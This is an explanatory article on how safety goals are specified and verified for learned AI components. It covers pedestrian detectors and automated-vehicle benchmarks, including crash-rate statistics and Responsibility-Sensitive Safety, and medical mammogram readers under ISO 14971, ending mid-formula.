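# Specifying Safety Goals for AI That Must Be Verified: Medical AI and Autonomous Vehicles

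## What a safety goal is and why learned software makes it hard to verify

A safety goal is a top-level statement of which harm a system must avoid and to what extent. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices write such goals early, derive detailed requirements from them, and check the finished product against those requirements. This practice was developed for hardware and hand-written software. It fits less well when part of the system is a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Two such components illustrate the difficulty. One is a camera-based detector that triggers a car's brakes when a pedestrian is in the way. The other is an AI reader that looks for cancer in screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays taken at regular intervals in women without symptoms.

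If only one camera image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate. Similarly, if six women in every thousand have breast cancer, a mammogram reader that calls every image normal is 99.4% accurate but finds no cancer. Even when a detector finds 99% of pedestrians, safety depends on which ones it misses. The missing 1% might be single images scattered at random, in which case the detector sees the person a tenth of a second later and the car still stops. Or it might be every person in dark clothing at night. False alarms matter too. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so false alarms in 1% of them could make the car brake unnecessarily 360 times an hour with traffic behind it.

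### The basic terms

Safety engineers use a small set of terms to put the question properly. The entries for the two examples are simplified illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Pedestrian detector | Mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | The car injures a pedestrian | A cancer grows untreated, or a healthy woman has a needless biopsy |
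| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path | The reader marks an image with a visible tumour as normal |
| Risk | How likely the harm is, combined with how severe it is | The chance of a collision, weighed with the likely injury | The chance of a missed cancer, weighed with the effect of the delay |
| Safety goal | The harm to avoid, and how far to avoid it | Avoid collisions that timely braking would prevent, down to an agreed rate | Avoid missed cancers, down to an agreed rate |
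| Acceptance criterion | The threshold that decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable | A maximum number of such collisions per million kilometres | No more missed cancers than radiologists have without the AI |
| Requirement | What a system or component must do under stated conditions | Report pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away | Flag a stated share of cancers on images from listed machines |
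| Verification | Checking that the system meets its requirements | Measure detection at 50 metres | Measure the share of cancers flagged |
| Validation | Checking that the requirements are the right ones for the real use | Ask whether 50 metres leaves room to stop | Ask whether radiologists act on the flags |

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe product can therefore still have hazards, and some risk always remains. The probability of harm depends on how often people meet the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid the harm, so the same detector poses a different risk on a motorway than outside a school.

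Engineering alone cannot determine how much risk is tolerable, because ISO/IEC base the answer on society's current values. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual sources for an acceptance criterion: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of experts and users. For the mammogram reader, the obvious existing system to compare it with is the radiologist.

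A system can pass verification by meeting its requirements and still fail validation because the requirements are wrong. One example requirement from Hawkins and colleagues is that a detector should identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. A detector could pass every test of that requirement and the car could still be dangerous, because a car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop.

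### How engineers check ordinary safety-critical software

The brakes that the detector would trigger show how conventional engineers assess safety. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) analysed an ordinary braking system for the US road safety agency, following the early phase of ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. They identified nine hazards, including insufficient deceleration, and rated them by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how well people could still control the outcome. They assigned the most stringent of the standard's four levels to losing control of the car's forward motion during hard braking in heavy traffic. The ratings involve judgement, and the analysts disagreed about how controllable the situation was in the case of unintended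 propulsion.

Becker and colleagues derived eight safety goals from the nine hazards. One goal is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions. They examined the system part by part to find what might cause it to fail that goal. In one case, the brake controller releases the pressure on a wheel for too long because it has not received a new wheel-speed reading. From their analysis, they derived 198 requirements for the system and its components. They also wrote 11 example test scenarios, a small fraction of what a real programme might need.

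They stopped before writing any code. In the remaining steps, a requirement might have the controller stop releasing pressure and warn the driver if no reading arrives within a set number of milliseconds. A programmer would turn that into a few lines of code, and a tester would cut the sensor signal and time the response. Anyone could then follow the test back through the code, the component requirement and the system requirement to the safety goal and the hazard, which engineers call traceability.

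The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise expects medical device makers to trace software requirements to system requirements. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) states that validation cannot be completed without a written requirements specification. One practical reason may be that changing software can introduce defects. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, 242 were due to software failures, and 192 of those came from changes made after the first release. Traceability lets an engineer who changes a line of code look up which requirements and tests it affects.

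Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) describes two general checks. Validation comes first and must show that the system will be safe in its environment if it meets its requirements. Verification must then show that the specification covers the requirements, that the code does what the specification states, and that any code the requirements don't call for is harmless.

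Testing alone cannot replace this work when failures must be very rare. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years. The chain from hazard to code provides most of the confidence because it gives engineers reasons to believe that the design contains few faults.

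### The specification gap

For the pedestrian detector, an engineer can name the hazard, state the goal and require the car to brake in time. But nobody can take the next step and define a pedestrian in terms of the camera's pixels. Even a definition in words is hard to get right. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates this with the Merriam-Webster definition, "a person going on foot", which taken literally leaves out a wheelchair user. The white paper suggests writing "person" instead, which is closer to what the engineers mean, but there is still a wide gap between the idea of a human being and the image that the software receives.

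Radiologists can likewise describe a tumour's typical signs, but they cannot give a rule that sorts every image. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) cite evidence that rules only partly capture such human categories, and that people also need examples. Engineers therefore turn to machine learning. They collect images, have people mark the pedestrians or tumours, and train a network to reproduce the marks.

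The training data then serve as the missing specification. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe learned components as ones that engineers specify using data. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) tries to use test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification, but still lists the lack of both specifications among the open problems.

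Salay and Czarnecki explain why the substitution fails. The rule about missing wheel-speed readings covers every case in which a reading is missing, including cases nobody imagined, whereas a training set covers only the images in it. Those images may not represent what the camera will encounter, and they are likely to include few dangerous situations because such situations are rare. Training does not verify the network either. A network trained to match a set of images will match them more or less by construction, so its success on them gives little assurance about the next image.

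They also estimated how many of the ISO 26262 software methods remain usable, using a weighted count. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, nearly all the testing methods remain usable but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural network that recognises pedestrians lacks both a specification and a readable implementation. If people could read its logic, though, they could spot errors in it without a specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

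Engineers can still set requirements for a learned component. Hawkins and colleagues give the example that no bounding box, the rectangle a detector draws around a person, may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. For cancer screening, they suggest rates of true and false positives, which measure how often the system flags images with cancer and how often it flags images without. A tester can check both requirements, but only on images in which somebody has already marked where the pedestrian or the cancer is, so the meaning of "pedestrian" still comes from marks made on individual images.

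The specification gap is different from ordinary model error. A model makes an error when people agree on the right answer and it gives a wrong one, as when a detector misses a woman standing in full view on a crossing. Hand-written programs make errors too, and better training data can reduce a learned model's errors. The gap concerns cases where nobody has settled the right answer. Should the detector report a person behind the glass of a bus shelter, or a cyclist who is pushing a bicycle? Should the mammogram reader flag a faint shadow over which two experienced radiologists disagree? A network could match every label in its test set and these questions would still be open, so a better model does not supply the missing specification. Rueß and Burton similarly distinguish difficulties inherent in the task from those introduced by a particular technique.

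Safety standards also reflect this difference. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, limits that standard to hazards from malfunctioning electronics. A detector that misses a person unlike anyone in its training data has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and vehicle engineers handle such cases under a separate standard.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand learned components well enough for classical assurance. They prefer to surround these components with simpler guards that engineers can assure in the conventional way. They concede that in a car such a guard usually has to perceive the road too, so it also relies on learned software.

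### Operating conditions and intended use

A goal like "never fail to brake for a pedestrian" covers an unlimited number of situations. Engineers limit it by stating where it applies. For an automated vehicle, they define an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. A medical device has an intended use, which covers the patients, condition, setting and clinical role for which a regulator authorises it.

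Becker and colleagues could aim to cover all operating conditions because brakes interact with their surroundings in relatively few ways. Six variables, such as speed, road surface and traffic, were enough to describe their 201 driving situations. They left out visibility because they assumed that braking had already begun. But visibility is one of the first conditions to state for a camera used to decide whether to brake.

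*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians, shows how an ODD turns into requirements on data. Heavy snowfall lies outside the ODD, so the training data contain no images of it. Every image with pedestrians must contain exactly one, which suggests that such a system is far from ready for a busy crossing. Hawkins and colleagues ask for the medical equivalent, in which the makers of a cancer screening system must define which types and configurations of X-ray machine it may take images from, and document the clinical pathway, including how closely an independent clinician checks the output. They also note that the setting can matter a great deal, as models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria.

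Such limits help only if developers can state them and users keep to them. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study with practitioners, lists an unclear design domain as one reason training data is hard to specify. ISO/IEC ask drafters of standards to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Misuse here would include a driver leaving the system on in snow, or a clinic feeding the reader images from an unlisted machine. Even a narrow ODD leaves much of the specification gap, because people on dry city streets in daylight still vary in size, posture and dress.

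### The assurance case

No single test or proof settles whether a system is safe enough, so developers bring together what they know in an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the vehicle industry the usual name is "safety case". Bloomfield and Rushby describe its parts. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, the evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Real cases break one top claim into many smaller ones, and engineers have several notations for setting them out. A very small case for the pedestrian detector could run as follows:

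- Claim: on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the detector reports pedestrians early enough for the car to stop.
- Argument: the car needs 25 metres to stop from that speed, and the detector reported pedestrians at 30 metres or more in tests that cover those streets and conditions.
- Evidence: braking measurements, detection results on marked test images, and a record of how the team chose the images.

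A reviewer would probably question the argument most, because it assumes that the test images resemble those the camera will capture in use and that the people who labeled them agreed on who counts as a pedestrian.

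## How safe an automated vehicle has to be

The example assurance case for the pedestrian detector supports only the claim that the detector reports people early enough for the car to stop. An automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within its ODD, needs a broader claim about how much harm it may still cause. Regulators and engineers use three main versions of that claim, and a vehicle can meet one but fail another. The versions are that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, that it causes less harm overall than human drivers do, and that it drives at least as well as a competent and careful driver.

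### The competing goals

Vehicle standards usually define safety as "no unreasonable risk". The European Union, for example, requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to its occupants and other road users. The goal covers every kind of hazard, including ones that no human driver poses, such as a faulty software update that reaches a thousand cars overnight. But it sets no threshold for what counts as unreasonable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) discusses an industry white paper that calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. It objects that the white paper's definitions seem, in practice, to give developers outsized influence over what is acceptable.

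According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a self-driving car meets the threshold of positive risk balance if it is safer overall than a human-driven car, usually measured by the fatality rate. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) discusses the idea alongside older criteria from other industries. One of these, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be generally at least as good as the existing one. Positive risk balance amounts to the same requirement, with human drivers as the existing system.

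The main argument for positive risk balance is that waiting leads to more deaths. A modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, cites the study on *Safety Impact*, a web page that compares its crash rates with those of human drivers.

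A competent and careful driver is sober, awake and attentive, so matching one is harder than beating the average driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes a draft UN regulation that combines the goal of matching such a driver with the absence of unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026, though adoption does not settle their legal force. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that earlier UN and EU rules also mixed the two goals, defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but using human performance as the baseline for accepting risk. This leaves unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

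### Where the goals disagree

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance and a driverless fleet kills 40 over the same distance. In 30 of the 40 deaths, nobody in the fleet car's position could have avoided the crash, for instance because another driver ran a red light at high speed. In the other 10, the detector missed a pedestrian who was in plain view, and any attentive driver would have braked.

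The fleet has a positive risk balance, because 60 more people are alive. It does not drive as well as a competent and careful driver, who would have avoided ten of the crashes. Whether its risk is unreasonable depends on facts missing from the totals, such as whether the developer knew about the fault and could have fixed it. It may also matter who died in those ten crashes. If they were all wheelchair users, the fleet has made the streets safer on average but more dangerous for that group. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* lists the risk to vulnerable road users among the things a credible target must account for.

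A defender of positive risk balance can reply that taking this fleet off the road would raise the number of deaths from 40 to 100, even if the ten pedestrians survived. That reply is strong if the only alternative is to have no fleet, but weaker if the developer can correct the detector, or keep the cars off the streets where it fails, and still keep most of the reduction in deaths. The underlying disagreement is over whether a safety goal should only limit the total harm or also guarantee each road user a certain standard of driving.

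The opposite conflict is also possible. If a fleet stopped for every doubtful shape at the roadside, no single stop would look careless, but the stops might cause so many rear-end collisions that total injuries rose.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper by researchers working with the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. The paper adds that such crashes may not represent the wider crash record. People evidently judge driverless cars by how they behave in particular situations as well as by their average performance.

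### Turning a careful driver into a test

Testers need a more definite standard than "competent and careful". A proposed revision of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle standards forum, treats the careful driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or both, and the proposal does not treat any of these options as better.

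A reference-driver model is a computer program that imitates how a careful driver would respond to danger. Testers run the model and the automated driving system (ADS) through the same simulated situation. If the model avoids the crash, they count the crash as preventable, and an ADS that fails to prevent it falls short of the standard.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains two such models. The simpler one handles a car cutting in from the next lane as follows:

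1. It ignores the other car as long as that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the car leaves that zone, the model waits 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake.
3. It then brakes if a collision is less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared after 0.6 seconds.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each, a car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed these events and replaced the volunteer's braking with a model's response. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

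The simpler model crashed in three of the 38 events. In the 34 events in which it reacted, it usually braked later than the human had, by a median of half a second. The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, which matters because a car moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second travels another 1.7 metres during the model's fixed 1.15-second delay. The second model, which predicts paths and brakes in proportion to the threat, never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 events, and once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

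If the reference driver is too slow, an ADS can pass even though it crashes where a careful person would not. If the reference driver is too cautious, crashes that no real driver could have prevented count as preventable, and the ADS has to meet a stricter goal than the regulation states. The 38 events favour the humans because the sample contains only situations in which drivers avoided a crash, and Olleja and colleagues recommend validating such models against crashes as well. Even so, a model meant to represent a careful driver should be able to avoid the crashes that ordinary volunteers avoided.

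Waymo uses another reference driver, called NIEON, who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises the existing models for being rule-based and handling only one to three other road users at a time. It proposes learning a reference driver from a large set of human driving data, which could cover busier scenes. But the reference driver would then have a specification gap too, because examples of driving would define "careful" in the same way that labelled images define "pedestrian".

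Behaviour-based approaches describe good driving directly, without using an imaginary driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method that uses formulas, called assertions, for the relationships between road users. One example would be the distance to the car in front. A driver counts as competent while these quantities stay within acceptable ranges. To find the ranges, expert assessors ride along with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Because driving cultures differ, researchers would have to repeat this work on a much larger scale to set thresholds for all of Europe.

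The choice of comparison group also matters when safety is measured by crash rate. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles and account for 30% of deaths. Everyone else then has a death rate of 0.70/0.98, or about 71% of the average. A fleet whose rate is 80% of the average would be safer than human drivers as a whole but more dangerous than unimpaired ones. Waymo acknowledges that comparing its vehicles with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but points out that nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover.

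### How many miles it takes to show a low rate

Whichever group developers choose, they need enough driving to measure the fleet's own rate. The clearest case is a fleet that has had no fatal crashes. Let r be the rate that the fleet must beat, in events per mile, and n the number of miles driven. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a fleet whose true rate is exactly r has no events with probability

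P(0 events) = e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer needs this probability to be at most 5%. Otherwise a fleet that only just fails the target could too easily have had a lucky run. Taking logarithms gives

rn ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so n ≥ 3/r

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US fatality rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The formula requires 273 million miles without a death for the lower rate and 214 million for the higher one. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in *Driving to safety* (2016) with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the time, this seemed to rule out proving safety on the road before deployment.

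Each death raises the number of miles the developer needs, from about 3/r with no deaths to 4.7/r with one and 6.3/r with two. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far more miles. If a fleet's true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive roughly 4 to 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers.

Showing that an automated fleet is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles when the events being compared are more frequent. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, so a fleet with no such crashes would need to drive only about 14 million miles to show that it does better on that measure. The published comparisons therefore concentrate on injuries and airbag deployments.

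The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools its miles across software and hardware releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. The pooled rate covers the fleet's past driving, and a new release could be better or worse.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for others to calculate rates, so the evidence concerns one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found that the cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. The second, published in 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction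 was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Two newer analyses from 2026, one by Teoh and colleagues and the other by Waymo, take different approaches to the main difficulty, unequal crash reporting. People often don't report crashes to the police, whereas US rules required robotaxi companies to report even light contact until June 2025. That month, the road safety agency set a minimum level of damage for reporting.

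| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Robotaxi crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would have reported to the police | Those with a reported injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in the whole urban area, without motorways | Police-reported crashes weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives, without motorways; injury crashes raised to allow for under-reporting |
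| Main results | 68% fewer crashes (95% interval 60–75%); 81% fewer injury crashes (68–89%) | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged that 78% were too minor for a person to have reported. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, and the Waymo comparison uses those. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash count.

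Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the human baseline, and about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. If Waymo's crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and the baseline is exact, the 95% intervals for the two reductions are roughly 79–85% and 85–99%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either reduction, and the more serious doubts are about whether the comparison is valid.

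In San Francisco, the estimate of how much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers depends heavily on the human baseline. Human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for that reason, but it also makes the human crash rate much higher. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either method, by about 76% in one and 90% in the other. The gap for crashes of all severities is smaller, at 35% in Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco figures.

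The choice of comparison vehicles makes less difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven models, which have modern driver assistance.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes studied by Teoh and colleagues were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. The effect may persist. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without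 a passenger. But empty cars cannot account for the whole reduction in injuries, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

The 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied were too few to show whether automated vehicles crash with pedestrians less often than human drivers do. They counted one such crash, a rate 76% below the human rate, but the interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. Waymo's longer record is more informative. It includes seven crashes with pedestrian injuries, compared with 93 expected at the baseline rate.

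The evidence on deaths is still weak. Teoh and colleagues' figures give human drivers about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. This differs from the national fatality rate because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths, leaves out motorways and covers only a few urban areas. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 over that distance and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers would take about 136 million miles with no fatal crashes, 215 million with one, or 286 million with two. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles to test for a difference.

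All these studies address positive risk balance, and the injury results support it strongly for Waymo's cars in the places where they have driven. The studies provide much less evidence about how the cars compare with a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a deployment "safe". Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same objection in its headline. The Waymo car was the likely or possible main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, which suggests good driving, but nobody has checked whether a careful driver would have avoided the other 54. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, in a safety case whose top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and does not treat its crash statistics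 as proof.

### A goal written as a rule of conduct

Crash rates can be measured only after a fleet has driven, so some engineers prefer a goal they can check at every moment. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses everyday driving principles as mathematical rules, including not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash.

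The rule for following another car assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. During its response time, the car behind is still accelerating, and then it brakes at a rate that it can be relied on to achieve. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents contact:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, t is the response time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at b₁ or harder, and the car in front brakes no harder than b₂. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

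Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the car behind and 8 for the car in front:

- During the response time, the car behind covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The car in front stops within 20²/16 = 25 metres.
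- The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

That is a gap of two seconds, close to what driving instructors recommend. A developer can check the rule in simulation or on the road, and does not need to accumulate mileage to know whether a car kept its distance at a given moment.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 22 metres if the car behind can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and rises to 56.5 metres if its response takes a full second instead of half a second. Whoever chooses these numbers is again deciding how much risk is tolerable. Cautious values make the car leave gaps that other drivers fill, while optimistic values leave too little room to stop on a wet road. The formula also gives too short a distance if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops in far less than 25 metres.

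RSS differs from both goals that compare the vehicle with people. It concerns only crashes that the car causes, so a fleet could obey it perfectly and still have a poor overall record because other drivers keep hitting its cars. It also classifies each situation as either safe or dangerous and requires the car to respond once the distance becomes unsafe, whereas a careful driver often slows down earlier, on seeing brake lights far ahead.

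The rule's most important omission is perception. It takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, but the car only has estimates of them. If the software in the worked example overestimates the speed of the car in front by 2 metres per second, it calculates a safe distance of 35.1 metres and follows more than five metres too closely while appearing to obey the rule. Missing an object entirely is worse, because the software then has no distance to compare with the safe one. If the detector does not report a pedestrian, the car can pass every check it performs and still hit the person.

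## How well a medical AI has to perform

Safety goals for medical AI take a different form from those for autonomous vehicles, even though missing a tumour on a mammogram is much the same kind of failure as missing a pedestrian. Pedestrians usually gain nothing from the car that endangers them, whereas patients accept a device's risks because they hope to benefit from it. The device's manufacturer therefore has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated intended use. This balance is harder to judge in breast screening because nearly all the women screened are healthy. If six in every thousand have breast cancer, a false alarm can harm any of the other 994 but cannot benefit them.

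### How manufacturers weigh risk against benefit

The usual process comes from ISO 14971, the standard published as ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It separates a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which somebody meets that hazard. For the mammogram reader, one chain of events could be:

- Hazard: the reader marks an image with a visible tumour as normal.
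- Hazardous situation: the radiologist agrees, and the clinic tells the woman that she is healthy.
- Harm: the cancer grows until she notices a lump, and she needs harsher treatment or dies.

The manufacturer estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* describes one way to estimate the probability, which is to multiply the probability of the hazardous situation (P₁) by the probability that it then leads to harm (P₂). Suppose the clinic wrongly reassures 4 women in 10,000, and the delay worsens the outcome for half of them. Then P₁ is 0.0004, P₂ is 0.5, and the probability of harm is 0.0002, or 2 women in 10,000. A more accurate reader would lower P₁, while more frequent screening would lower P₂ by giving a missed cancer less time to grow. Van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst outcomes,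 because a milder harm can carry more risk if it is much more common. Needless biopsies may be one such harm.

If the risk is too high, the manufacturer has three ways to control it, in order of preference:

1. Change the design so that the hazardous situation cannot arise, for instance by making the software reject images from unlisted X-ray machines.
2. Add a protective measure, such as a second radiologist for suspicious images.
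3. Give users warnings, instructions or training.

The risk that remains after control measures is the residual risk. If it is still too high and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer may try to show that the benefits outweigh it. If the benefits do not, the manufacturer has to modify the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. The manufacturer then weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits, because several small risks can add up to a large one. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer checks that it has carried out its risk management plan. Afterwards, it keeps collecting safety information from production and use.

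ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any levels. The final draft of its guide to applying the process to machine learning (ISO, 2026) adds that developers should decide at the start how well the finished device must perform, so that test results cannot influence the target. The certification organisation NSF reviewed the published guide in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) and found that it lists concerns but rarely gives amounts or ways to measure them.

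In practice, developers may start from performance metrics instead of potential harm. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) interviewed two healthcare companies, one of which makes a mammogram reader. Both judged safety mostly by performance metrics, without explicitly deriving them from the wider system's safety requirements. The mammogram company said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety. That is reasonable when a new model makes fewer errors of every kind, but often a model misses fewer cancers only by raising more false alarms, and somebody has to decide which kind of error matters more.

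### What accuracy means for 10,000 women

Three measures describe a screening test's errors. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer, with a reader that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

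| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Cleared | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The reader finds 54 cancers, misses six and raises 497 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is 54/551, so only about 10% of its alarms are real. Its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity look good, but healthy women outnumber those with cancer by 166 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If specificity rose to 98.5%, false alarms would fall to 149 and about 27% of alarms would be real.

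Predictive value also changes with the intended use. In a clinic for women with symptoms, perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 would have cancer. A reader with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 900 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Developers often test on image collections with extra cancers, and the predictive value measured there is a poor guide to the predictive value in a screening clinic.

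### Choosing between misses and false alarms

AI mammogram readers typically give each examination a score, and the developer or clinic chooses the threshold score at which the AI flags an examination. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but flags more healthy women. Each threshold gives one combination of sensitivity and specificity, known as an operating point.

The best operating point depends on how bad each error is. Let M be the cost of a missed cancer and F the cost of a false alarm, counting harm to the woman as well as money. If π is the share of women with cancer, the average cost of errors per woman is

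cost = π × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × F

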